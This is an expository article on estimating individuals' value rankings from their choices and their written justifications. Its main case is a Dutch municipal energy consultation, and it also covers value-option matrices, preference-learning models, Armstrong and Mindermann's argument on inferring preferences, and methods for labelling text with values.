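# Inferring people's values from their choices and their justifications, and handling disagreement between the two

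## Background: values, choices and justifications

Governments that consult citizens on a decision can infer what those citizens value from the options they choose and the reasons they write, but the two sometimes disagree. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) give the example of a consultation on subsidies for solar panels. A citizen supports a subsidy that policy-makers associate with sustainability, based on expert advice or other supporters' comments, but writes only about saving money. An analyst who saw only the choice would rank sustainability high among this citizen's values, while one who saw only the text would rank economic efficiency high instead.

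This difference can also affect later decisions. A citizen who wants lower bills and a citizen who wants lower emissions can support the same subsidy, then disagree when the municipality proposes a different one. Liscio and colleagues therefore argue that counting supporters gives policy-makers only superficial information, and that knowing the trade-offs behind that support helps them with long-term policy and similar decisions later.

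### Terms

A value is an abstract standard, such as self-determination or cost-effectiveness, that a person treats as a reason for or against an option. Two people can share a value and still disagree about the options, for instance because each expects a different plan to be cheapest.

A value ranking is the order of importance that a person gives to a fixed list of values in one decision context. Liscio and colleagues define it as a relation that is reflexive, transitive and total. Totality means that, for any two values on the list, the person either ranks one above the other (*a* ≻ *b*) or ranks them equally (*a* ∼ *b*). Transitivity means that someone who ranks landscape above cost, and cost above leadership, also ranks landscape above leadership. Five values allow 120 different rankings without ties and 541 with them. The definition excludes people who find two values impossible to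 compare. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that such people may exist, but use only total rankings because incomplete ones are hard to aggregate fairly.

A choice is what a participant selects, or how they divide points among options. A justification is the text a participant writes to explain a choice. Most of the research on this subject comes from Delft University of Technology, where papers usually call this text a "motivation". Liscio's (2024) dissertation, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, uses "justification", which is safer because the reasons people write to defend a choice may not be the ones that led them to make it.

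A large consultation produces thousands of justifications, more than a municipality can easily read and label by hand. Researchers therefore use language models, computer programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text. After further training on examples that people have labelled, a model can label each new justification with the values it appears to express.

### Value inference

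Estimating one person's ranking is part of a larger task that Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, call value inference. They divide it into three steps:

- identification, which settles what values are relevant to the decision;
- estimation, which determines how each person ranks those values;
- aggregation, which combines the individual rankings into one or more rankings for the group.

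Both actions and justifications are the raw data. Liscio's later dissertation divides the work slightly differently. It makes labelling texts a separate step between identification and estimation, and moves aggregation outside the core framework. In either version, conflicts between choices and justifications appear during estimation, though they may originate earlier. For example, if nobody listed thrift as a value, no later calculation can show that the solar-panel citizen cares about it.

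A government has good reasons to estimate each individual's values rather than measure only the population's average. If half of a town ranks landscape first and cost last, and the other half does the reverse, the average is a tie that no resident holds. Liscio and colleagues warn of this problem in their 2023 framework and suggest computing several consensus rankings where people fall into clusters. Aggregation also involves an ethical choice. A utilitarian rule looks for the ranking closest to the majority, while an egalitarian rule minimises the distance between the consensus and the person furthest from it. Applying the egalitarian rule requires knowing each individual's values. With individual estimates, a government can also check each estimate with the person it describes.

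The same need arises for AI systems that act on people's behalf. Liscio argues that developers cannot simply give such a system one fixed set of priorities, because it would probably reflect those of a small and powerful group. To respect its user's wish for privacy, a system needs information about how much weight that user gives to privacy, and in which situations.

Psychologists have long obtained individual value rankings by asking people about their values in questionnaires such as the Schwartz Value Survey. The 2023 framework paper argues that direct questions often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match real-life behaviour. Questionnaires also tend to separate values from the situations in which people apply them. For example, someone who generally places freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. As evidence, Liscio cites Boyd and colleagues,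 who found that values drawn from free text, such as Facebook status messages, predicted real-world behaviour better than those from questionnaires.

These objections are reasons not to rely on questionnaires alone, but they also apply in part to the alternatives. A person who divides points among policy options on a website is also answering a somewhat hypothetical question. Liscio and colleagues list participants' own reports as one possible starting point for their estimates.

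### Where a list of values comes from

Ranking values requires a list of values to rank. One option is to use a general list meant for all cultures and situations. The best known, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, has ten basic values: tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Another list, from Moral Foundations Theory, has five pairs of virtue and vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

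General lists of values allow comparison across countries and topics, but they can be too coarse for a particular decision. A municipality planning wind farms gains more from knowing that residents prefer an unspoilt landscape to energy independence than from knowing that they prefer security to self-direction. This is the argument for context-specific values, which researchers define within and for a single context.

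*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for drawing up such a list from a collection of written opinions. People make all the judgements about values, and language software selects what they read next. In the exploration phase, each annotator works alone and sees one opinion at a time. After each opinion, the annotator may add a value, with a name and some keywords, or revise an earlier one. The software represents every opinion and value as a list of 768 numbers so it can measure how similar they are. For each unread opinion, it finds the distance to the nearest opinion that someone in the group has seen or value on the annotator's own list, and it shows the opinion for which that distance is largest. This lets annotators see the variety in a collection without reading all of it, and they stop when new opinions no longer change their lists.

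In the consolidation phase, the annotators pool their lists and discuss the values two at a time, starting with the most similar pair. They may merge the two values, reword them to make the difference clearer, or leave them unchanged. Finally, they write a defining goal for each value, stating what a person who holds it wants in this context.

*What Values should an Agent Align with?*, by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, reports the fullest test of the method, with 80 participants. Six annotators, in two groups of three, listed values for two Dutch consultations, one on relaxing COVID-19 measures (59,461 opinions) and one on energy policy (3,221 opinions). Exploration took a little over an hour per person, and consolidation took about two hours per group. For the energy consultation, one group ended with 14 values and the other with 13.

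Two evaluators then judged whether knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help a policy-maker. They rated the energy values far more useful for energy policy than Schwartz's values, and the COVID-19 values more useful for pandemic policy. The paper calls these evaluators policy experts, but the result depends on just two graduate students with a background in technology and policy. The other 72 participants were crowd workers, whose answers were more mixed. They found the descriptions of Schwartz's values clearer than those of the energy values, but when they labeled actual opinions, they used the context-specific values more often and agreed with one another more. Agreement was low for every list, which suggests that even people find it hard to say which values a text expresses.

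The study also examined whether the two groups had found the same values. It counted two values as overlapping if crowd workers had applied both to at least one of the same opinions. By this lenient standard, each value on one group's list overlapped with at least one on the other's. The names on the energy lists still differ. The first list includes sustainability and effectiveness, while the second has neither but includes technical reliability and a free market economy. A ranking of values is only as informative as the list it ranks, and careful annotators working from the same texts will not always produce the same list.

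### The Súdwest-Fryslân consultation

The energy opinions came from Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands that wanted its residents' help in planning a move to renewable energy. Earlier sustainable-energy projects had met with public resistance. The consultation ran from 10 April to 3 May 2020. It was a participatory value evaluation, an online survey in which participants see policy options and their effects, then advise the government within certain limits. *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022) describes how a group of 45 citizens first drafted the options. The online consultation then put them to the wider public, and a citizens' forum turned the results into recommendations. The council adopted the forum's advice in full on 29 September 2020, according to *De RES in Súdwest-Fryslân* (2021), published by VNG, the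 association of Dutch municipalities.

In all, 1,376 people took part, about 2% of the inhabitants. The organisers recruited them through newspapers, social media, a letter to 10,000 households and a panel agency (Spruit and Mouter, 2020, *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente*). Each participant could divide 100 points among six options. The organisers had designed the options to provoke reactions, not as concrete plans, and the options differ as much in who should be in charge as in what to build.

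| Option | Content | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | The municipality takes the lead and relieves residents of the burden | 29.05 |
| o2 | Residents do it themselves: they generate energy and keep control of it | 21.72 |
| o3 | The market determines what happens | 9.39 |
| o4 | Large-scale generation in a small number of places | 15.01 |
| o5 | A focus on storage: the municipality becomes the battery of the Netherlands | 12.96 |
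| o6 | The municipality becomes a major energy supplier for the Netherlands | 4.71 |

The averages that Liscio and colleagues report add up to about 93, so some participants probably left points unspent. Most people spread their points over several options. The two options that leave control with the municipality or the residents received more than half of the points, while 44% of participants gave nothing to the market option and 58% gave nothing to becoming a national supplier. Volunteers may have skewed the result somewhat, since Spruit and Mouter found that they gave slightly more points to o2 than people from a random sample did.

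After dividing their points, participants could write a justification for each option they had given points to. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 wrote at least one, for a total of 3,229 justifications, or about 3.7 each on average. The other 500 gave only their choices. Participants could support the same option because of different values. One supporter of concentrating wind and solar parks in a few places (o4) wrote that large scale is the most efficient, while another was willing to sacrifice a limited area to spare the rest of the landscape.

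Four annotators read the justifications and marked the words that related to values. They had studied general theories of value beforehand, but built their list from the texts, independently of the Axies experiments, and agreed on 18 values. For their work on estimating rankings, Liscio and colleagues kept every value with at least 250 labels except "necessity", which left five. They dropped "necessity", which had 431 labels, because they considered it poorly formulated, since it described technical steps that participants thought unavoidable.

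| Value | Name | Meaning in this consultation | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Cost-effectiveness | Money is well spent, projects pay off and costs stay reasonable | 509 |
| v2 | Nature and landscape | The environment and the Frisian landscape stay intact | 433 |
| v3 | Leadership | Someone, often the municipality, takes charge and gives clarity | 458 |
| v4 | Cooperation | Residents, groups and organisations work together on a goal | 307 |
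| v5 | Self-determination | Residents make and carry out their own decisions on renewable energy | 391 |

The shorter list makes the calculations manageable, but its five values account for only 2,098 of the 4,433 labels that the annotators assigned, or 47%. A participant who wrote only about the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, a value with 185 labels, looks in the reduced data like someone who expressed no value. Yet 14% of the participants who wrote about their concerns raised fairness, and Spruit and Mouter found it much more prominent there than in participants' explanations of their points. According to VNG, the forum's advice to the council also included justice and fair distribution among its six guiding principles. What people say they value depends partly on the question, and asking them to justify giving points to an option invites reasons in its favour more than worries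 about it.

A participant's choices and justifications can yield different value rankings for several reasons. The person may sincerely state values that their actions do not serve (the value-action gap). The language model may have given the justification a wrong label or missed a correct one (misclassification). The value-option matrix, the analyst's table of which values are relevant to which option, may not match how the person sees the options. The value the person had in mind may be missing from the list, or the person may have written too little to support a ranking.

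## Estimating a value ranking from choices

When a resident gives 30 points to leaving energy to the market, the points alone don't show why. To treat them as evidence of the resident's values, an analyst must first decide which values the market option serves. Liscio and colleagues record such decisions in a value-option matrix, with a row for each value and a column for each option. A cell is one if the value is relevant to the option and zero if it is not.

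### Building the value-option matrix

Liscio and colleagues filled in the matrix from the justifications. Because each justification concerns a single option, the annotators' labels show how often people mentioned each value when writing about that option.

| Labels | o1 Municipality leads | o2 Residents do it | o3 Market | o4 Few large sites | o5 Storage | o6 National supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
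| v1 Cost-effectiveness | 90 | 85 | 102 | 85 | 89 | 58 |
| v2 Nature and landscape | 50 | 29 | 11 | 269 | 27 | 47 |
| v3 Leadership | 349 | 40 | 42 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| v4 Cooperation | 80 | 131 | 35 | 17 | 13 | 31 |
| v5 Self-determination | 35 | 305 | 7 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 604 | 590 | 197 | 392 | 160 | 155 |

(One sentence in the paper places the 349 leadership labels under o3, but the table and its totals put them under o1.)

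A cell is set to one if at least 20 justifications, across all participants, link the value to the option. Cost-effectiveness meets this threshold for all six options. Landscape meets it for every option except the market option, and self-determination meets it for storage with exactly 20 justifications. The resulting matrix has 21 ones and 9 zeros.

| Relevant? | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 | o5 | o6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
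| v1 Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v2 Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v3 Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v4 Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v5 Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), an earlier conference version, differs in one cell, where it treats cooperation as relevant to o4. Both versions report 17 labels for that cell, which is below the threshold of 20.

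Every participant starts with the same matrix, though some methods later change it for people whose choices and justifications conflict. The ranking calculated from this matrix combines one person's points with what the whole population wrote, although Liscio and colleagues describe it as based on choices alone. Participants who wrote nothing still receive a ranking, but the analyst interprets their points using the reasons others wrote. A conflict between a person's choice-based and justification-based rankings may therefore mean only that the person had unusual reasons for a common choice.

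The threshold also favours options that people wrote more about, because it is based on the number of labels a value received rather than its share of the option's labels. Landscape counts as relevant to o2 with 29 of the 590 labels (5%), but self-determination does not count as relevant to o6, although it has 16 of the 155 labels (10%).

An analyst could fill in the matrix without using the current justifications. Liscio and colleagues suggest starting from an earlier consultation, from policy-makers' own estimates, or from separate estimates for different demographic groups. Each would make the choice-based ranking more independent of the justifications, but the matrix would then reflect someone else's view of what the options mean.

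### From points to a ranking

To score the values, Liscio and colleagues multiply the matrix by the participant's points:

U = VO × C

Here *C* is the list of points the participant gave to the six options, *VO* is the value-option matrix, and *U* is the resulting list of five scores. Each value's score is the total points given to the options for which it has a one in the matrix. Sorting the values by score gives the choice-based ranking, R_C, and values with equal scores tie.

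Liscio and colleagues illustrate this with an invented participant who divides the points as (10, 20, 30, 20, 0, 20). This person likes the market option best, gives nothing to storage, and spreads the other 70 points over the remaining four options. The scores are:

- v1, cost-effectiveness: 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 100
- v2, nature and landscape: 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70
- v3, leadership: 10 + 20 + 30 = 60
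- v4, cooperation: 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80
- v5, self-determination: 10 + 20 + 0 = 30

The estimated ranking is therefore v1 ≻ v4 ≻ v2 ≻ v3 ≻ v5. It keeps only the order of the scores, so it does not imply that the participant cares more than three times as much about cost as about self-determination.

The matrix determines much of this order, whatever the participant does. Cost-effectiveness has a one for every option, so it collects every point a person spends. It always comes first or ties for first, as Liscio and colleagues acknowledge. Cooperation has a one wherever leadership does, and one more for o6, so leadership can tie with cooperation but never rank above it. For the same reason, self-determination can never rank above landscape. A participant's points can reverse the order of only four of the ten pairs of values.

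Points given to o1 and o2, the two most popular options, don't affect the ranking, because both options have a one for every value and raise all five scores equally. Someone who gave all 100 points to residents doing it themselves would appear to rank all five values equally, even though more than half of the labels on that option are for self-determination.

The same limits explain many of the ties. The scores for cost and landscape differ by the number of points a participant gave the market option, so the two values tie for first for the 44% of participants who gave it none. Similarly, the scores for cooperation and leadership differ by the points given to o6, so those values tie for the 58% who gave o6 none.

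Liscio and colleagues found that the average choice-based ranking across all participants put cost first, landscape second and cooperation third. Self-determination and leadership came last, with no significant difference between them. However, leadership was the second most common of the five labels, and about three quarters of its uses concerned o1, an option whose points cannot affect the ranking. Its low rank therefore doesn't show that residents cared little about it.

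### How much depends on the threshold

Liscio and colleagues chose a threshold of 20 labels. Applying their method to the same counts with other thresholds changes the example participant's ranking.

| Threshold | Scores for v1 to v5 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (100, 100, 80, 100, 50) | v1 ∼ v2 ∼ v4 ≻ v3 ≻ v5 |
| 15 | (100, 70, 60, 100, 50) | v1 ∼ v4 ≻ v2 ≻ v3 ≻ v5 |
| 20 | (100, 70, 60, 80, 30) | v1 ≻ v4 ≻ v2 ≻ v3 ≻ v5 |
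| 30 | (100, 50, 60, 80, 30) | v1 ≻ v4 ≻ v3 ≻ v2 ≻ v5 |
| 50 | (100, 30, 10, 30, 20) | v1 ≻ v2 ∼ v4 ≻ v5 ≻ v3 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 swaps landscape and leadership in the ranking. Landscape has 29 labels for o2, so at a threshold of 30 it loses the participant's 20 points for that option. If one more resident had mentioned the landscape when writing about o2, the order would have stayed the same. Cost-effectiveness ranks first at every threshold up to 58, the lowest count in its row.

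An analyst could avoid a threshold by replacing the ones and zeros with each value's share of an option's labels. Cost would receive 102/197 of the points a participant gives to the market option, and landscape 11/197. The example participant's scores become about 31.7, 23.3, 14.6, 16.0 and 14.5, which puts landscape ahead of cooperation. Points on o1 and o2 also matter under this method, so a person who gives everything to o2 has self-determination as their top value. The shares still describe what other people wrote. The last three scores are also so close that their order means little.

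Neither version of the matrix can show that an option harms a value. A resident might give no points to o4 because large wind farms would spoil the view from their village. The formula would treat this as a lack of support for the values linked to o4, including landscape, and so lower the score of the value that led to the decision. Liscio and colleagues recognise that options can work against values, but the annotators labelled only values that supported a choice.

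### Models that estimate weights

A ranking also leaves out how much of one value a person would give up for another. Economists and transport researchers usually estimate such trade-offs with random-utility models. In these models, an option's utility is the sum of how well it serves each value, weighted by how much that value matters to the person, plus a random term for everything the analyst has not measured. The analyst looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

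A worked example by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows what weights add to a ranking. A driver can go through the city centre or take the motorway. The city route is a little faster but uses much more fuel. On a scale where higher is better, it scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Suppose the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability:

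- City: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
- Motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver prefers the motorway, even though efficiency matters more to them and the city route is more efficient. An analyst who assumed that people always follow their top value would wrongly conclude that sustainability matters more to the driver. If the analyst instead assumes that the driver weighs both values, the choice shows only that efficiency has less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability, because above that ratio the driver would choose the city route. Choices between other routes would narrow the range. The weights depend on the units, so "twice as important" means little unless the scales for time and fuel are given.

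To allow for inconsistent choices, researchers often turn the difference in utility into a probability. A common formula for two options, *e* and *e′*, is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(choose *e* over *e′*) = exp(A(*e*)) / [exp(A(*e*)) + exp(A(*e′*))]

Here *A* is the total utility of an option. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, and a larger difference moves the probability towards 0% or 100%. The utilities of the driver's two routes differ by only 0.2, so the model predicts that the driver will take the motorway about 55% of the time. A difference of 2 would raise this to 88%.

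Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to sequences of actions, such as every turn on a drive through a city. The analyst assumes that the person acts well according to some reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for a function that would produce the observed behaviour. If the analyst already has a separate reward function for each value, they only need to find the weights that combine them.

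### Learning what values mean and how groups weigh them

All of these models require a score for how well each option serves each value. In the value-option matrix, the score is either one or zero. Holgado-Sánchez and co-authors have developed methods that learn graded scores, which they call a grounding, from comparisons. For example, people say which of two options better serves comfort, and a neural network learns scores that fit their answers. The methods then estimate how much weight people give to each value.

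Of these tests, only the one in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses real people's choices. The data come from a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains, without asking the travellers what comfort meant. When a route was better on only one of these, the network determined which route was more comfortable.

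The method assumes that everyone shares the same understanding of each value, called its grounding, but that groups of people weigh the values differently. It starts with provisional groups, then repeatedly assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best predict that traveller's choices and adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit the new groups. The grounding takes priority, so the method cannot improve its predictions by redefining "cheap" to mean "fast". Because this process can end at a poor solution, an outer loop keeps several candidate solutions and sometimes changes one at random.

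A single set of weights for all travellers matched 80.7% of their choices on average. With three groups, the figure rose to 84.5%:

| Group | Travellers (average over ten runs) | Main weights | Notable difference from the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 92% comfort | Fewer business trips |
| Time | 88 | 70% time, 26% comfort | 23% on business trips, against 9% overall |
| Cost | 38 | 89% cost | 16% on shopping trips, against 8% overall |

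Travellers in the time group had household incomes about 10% above average, and those in the cost group about 9% below. The method was not given data on income or trip purpose, so these differences are some evidence that the groups are real. Even the two most similar sets of weights favoured different routes in more than 40% of the comparisons.

The result for comfort needs more caution. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everyone, comfort received 99% of the weight and cost none. They suggest this happened because in 28% of the comparisons neither route was better on both changes and intervals, so the network could define comfort in whatever way best explained the choices. A loosely defined value can therefore take weight from the others. The researchers also partly decided the number of groups, because the method always used as many as they allowed. Their quality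 index favoured two groups, but they chose three because two barely improved on one.

The two 2026 methods handle sequences of decisions and were tested only on simulated people. The method for individual agents, by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, learns the grounding from comparisons, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find each agent's weights. In one test, firefighters in a burning building balance professionalism, meaning good and safe practice, against proximity, meaning saving lives at any cost. The method recovered their weights to within about 0.002 and correctly predicted more than 99% of their preferences between random courses of action.

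The other test, Roadworld, uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. Simulated drivers choose routes according to the weights they give to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced their behaviour perfectly but did not always find their weights. For a driver with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it estimated about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares about time and one who cares about fuel often take the same route. More data on the same routes would not distinguish them. In this test the errors did not reverse the order of any two values with different weights, which suggests that a ranking may be correct even when the estimated weights are wrong. Stronger correlations between values could still make the ranking unreliable.

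*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gathers further evidence as it learns how each group would behave. It generates new examples of behaviour, which members of the society then compare. The paper tests the method on 15 simulated firefighters with five sets of weights among them, and on 28 simulated users of a self-driving car with 14 sets, who balanced reaching a destination against safety and comfort.

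| Method | Firefighter preferences matched | Car preferences matched |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 method, without follow-up questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| An existing method that learns several objectives from preferences | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The 2025 method's reward functions also produced very poor behaviour in both simulations, despite matching most of the comparisons. A model can fit people's past choices fairly well and still predict poorly what they would want in new situations. The new method performed much better, but it divided the car users into only four to six groups, so it grouped together many people with different weights. It also learned the meaning of comfort less accurately than that of the other two values, matching about 75% of the comparisons for comfort and 88% for each of the others.

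These methods could not directly replace the value-option matrix in Súdwest-Fryslân. Each Swiss traveller made nine choices, while each resident divided points among the same six options once. Nobody asked the residents which of two energy plans better served cooperation or self-determination. A future consultation could collect such comparisons, but this would take participants more time. The methods also assume that people broadly agree on what each value means, and people may agree less about leadership in energy policy than about speed in rail travel.

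### Why choices alone cannot reveal values

An observer could resolve the ambiguity in Roadworld by watching the same drivers on roads where driving fast uses more fuel, to see whether they prefer to save time or fuel. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a deeper ambiguity that remains even if the observer knows what a person would do in every situation. It arises because people do not always choose what best serves their values, so an observer has to infer both the values and the mistakes from the same behaviour.

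Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two components. A reward function, *R*, represents what the person wants. A planner, *p*, represents how the person turns those wants into actions, including every bias and limitation. Together they produce the person's behaviour, or policy, *π*:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only the person's behaviour, *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that produces *π* no matter what the person wants. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any set of preferences.

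Suppose that a resident always picks the cheaper of two energy plans. At least four explanations fit:

| What the resident wants | How the resident chooses |
|---|---|
| Low costs | Picks the plan that best serves this aim |
| High costs | Picks the plan that worst serves this aim |
| An unspoilt landscape | Looks only at prices, because they are easiest to compare |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the cheaper plan out of habit |

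All four predict the same choices, but they imply different ways for a municipality to help the resident. If the resident wants low costs, the municipality should build the cheaper plan. If the resident wants to protect the landscape, it should make the effects on the landscape easier to see. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, contrasts such cases with science, where two theories that always make identical predictions are equally useful in practice.

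Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot rule out the absurd explanations by choosing the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner, *p*, and a reward function, *R*. Reversing both parts of any sensible description of a person gives someone who wants the opposite of everything the original wanted and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. The reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program needs only a few extra symbols. Explanations such as "acts out of habit and wants nothing" may be even simpler than the sensible one, because they do not have to separate a person's biases from their aims.

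This second claim is less secure than the first. A realistic account of human wants and biases is complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that produces the behaviour might contain something like that account. Armstrong and Mindermann present their simplicity results as semi-formal, partly because program length depends on the programming language. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, because even if it is slightly longer than the sensible one, a difference of a few symbols is a weak reason to be confident about what someone wants.

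Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. People constantly make such assumptions, for instance when they judge one another to be irrational. They often agree in these judgements, which suggests that they share many of the same assumptions.

Every method in this section relies on assumptions of this kind. The formula U = VO × C treats points given to an option as support for the values linked to it, which rules out the resident who works against their own aims. The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes but treats them as random. If people make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by always looking at prices first, the mistake will appear in the estimates as a preference. Some researchers therefore model a particular bias, such as giving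 too little weight to the future, and estimate it together with the person's preferences, but this works only for biases they thought to include.

More evidence can also help, and Siebert and colleagues and Liscio and colleagues both respond to this argument by proposing people's justifications as that evidence. If the resident who picked the cheaper plan writes that large wind farms would ruin the view, the landscape explanation becomes much more plausible. But writing is also behaviour, so the argument applies to it too. A justification supports a conclusion about values only if the analyst assumes that people usually mean what they write and have some idea of their own reasons. That assumption can be wrong, but it is easier to defend than the assumption that people divide their points exactly according to their values, and the analyst can ask the participant whether it holds in a particular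 case.

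## Estimating a value ranking from justifications

Liscio and colleagues turn a participant's texts into a ranking in four steps:

1. Participants write a separate explanation for each option they gave points to.
2. An annotator or a language model labels each text with the values it expresses, which may be none.
3. Each value receives one point for every text that mentions it.
4. Sorting the values by their points gives the justification-based ranking, R_M. Values with equal points tie.

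The method needs no value-option matrix, so the analyst does not have to decide in advance which values each option serves. It relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. Someone who values privacy, for example, will consider how a proposal affects privacy. Liscio and colleagues infer that if people reach a choice by weighing their values, those values should appear in the reasons they write. The inference does not cover people who choose out of habit or on a quick impression, and who may invent their reasons afterwards.

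### A worked example

Suppose that the example participant justifies three of the five options they supported:

| Option | Points | Justification | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 Municipality leads | 10 | None | |
| o2 Residents do it | 20 | "We can decide this for ourselves." | v5 Self-determination |
| o3 Market | 30 | "Somebody has to take charge, and companies will." | v3 Leadership |
| o4 Few large sites | 20 | "This keeps the rest of the countryside open." | v2 Nature and landscape |
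| o5 Storage | 0 | None | |
| o6 National supplier | 20 | None | |

The counts for v1 to v5 are (0, 1, 1, 0, 1), so the ranking is v2 ∼ v3 ∼ v5 ≻ v1 ∼ v4. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation, which came first and second in this participant's choice-based ranking, share last place.

Landscape, leadership and self-determination tie because the participant gave one reason for each, while cost and cooperation tie because the participant mentioned neither, so their tie is no evidence of how they compare. If the participant had added one sentence explaining the points for o6 by the income it would bring, cost would have joined the three values in first place.

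An analyst could break some of these ties by weighting each mention of a value by the points the participant gave to the option being justified. Leadership would then score 30, and landscape and self-determination 20 each. However, the ranking would partly repeat the participant's choices, so the analyst could no longer treat the choices and justifications as separate evidence.

Most residents wrote too little for the method to rank all five values without ties. Such a ranking needs a different number of labels for each value, such as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. That takes at least ten labels, and the top value must appear in at least four justifications. Residents who wrote anything averaged slightly fewer than four justifications and about 2.4 labels across the five values. The method can only rank all the values equally for the 500 who wrote nothing. By contrast, *Do Differences in Values Influence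 Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023) builds value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments, or about 600 per person.

Leadership came first in participants' average justification-based ranking, followed by cost and landscape, then self-determination and cooperation, with no significant difference within either pair. In the average choice-based ranking, leadership had shared last place.

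### Ways of labelling the texts

All of these counts depend on the labels. Researchers have four main ways to produce them:

| Method | What it needs | What it can notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coding | Trained readers, definitions and time | Unstated reasons, irony and local context | Readers disagree |
| Word lists | A list of typical words for each value | Explicit wording | Misses paraphrases and cannot tell approval from rejection |
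| Trained classifier | Many labelled texts, preferably on the same topic | Phrasings that resemble its examples | Needs new examples for a new list of values |
| Prompted large language model | Definitions, an output format and perhaps a few examples | Unstated reasons, and values for which nobody has labelled examples | Can read too much into a remark or miss its context |

Human coding is slow. For *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) had three crowd workers check each of 9,324 short arguments for 54 values, about 1.5 million judgements in total. Word lists avoid this work, and an analyst can see exactly which word produced a label. But a list that contains "cheap" and "profit" will not find cost-effectiveness in "we would only have to dig up the road once".

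A classifier can learn such phrasings if its training examples include similar ones. Liscio and colleagues trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, on the annotators' labels to assign any number of the five values to a new justification. The examples also limit what a classifier can learn. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues expanded an earlier dataset partly because 95% of its arguments came from the United States.

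A prompted model can work from instructions alone. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) have a model score each of 19 values as 1 if it is central to a text, 0.5 if the text only touches on it and 0 if it is not relevant. The prompt in *Taking a SEAT* (2025) lists a fixed set of values and can include a few worked examples, such as a sentence about lower speed limits paired with the values "have a safe country" and "be responsible".

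Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, compared several of these approaches. They trained 1,079 Americans to recognise 19 values, then had each rate 30 posts from the social network X. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders.

| Compared with one reader's ratings | Average correlation |
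|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt only | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to that reader | 0.334 |

The correlations are low partly because most posts express few values, so one different rating can greatly change the order. Still, people disagreed about what the posts expressed, even after training. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly readers held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A small team of annotators may therefore introduce its own values into the labels.

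The poor result for prompting alone comes from a 2024 model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite later tests in which prompted models matched the consensus of human readers more closely than individual readers did. In the comparison by Epstein and colleagues, results improved further when the model used each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions to predict how that reader would label a new post. But people running a consultation need to know what the writer meant, and a model could match every reader and still be wrong about that.

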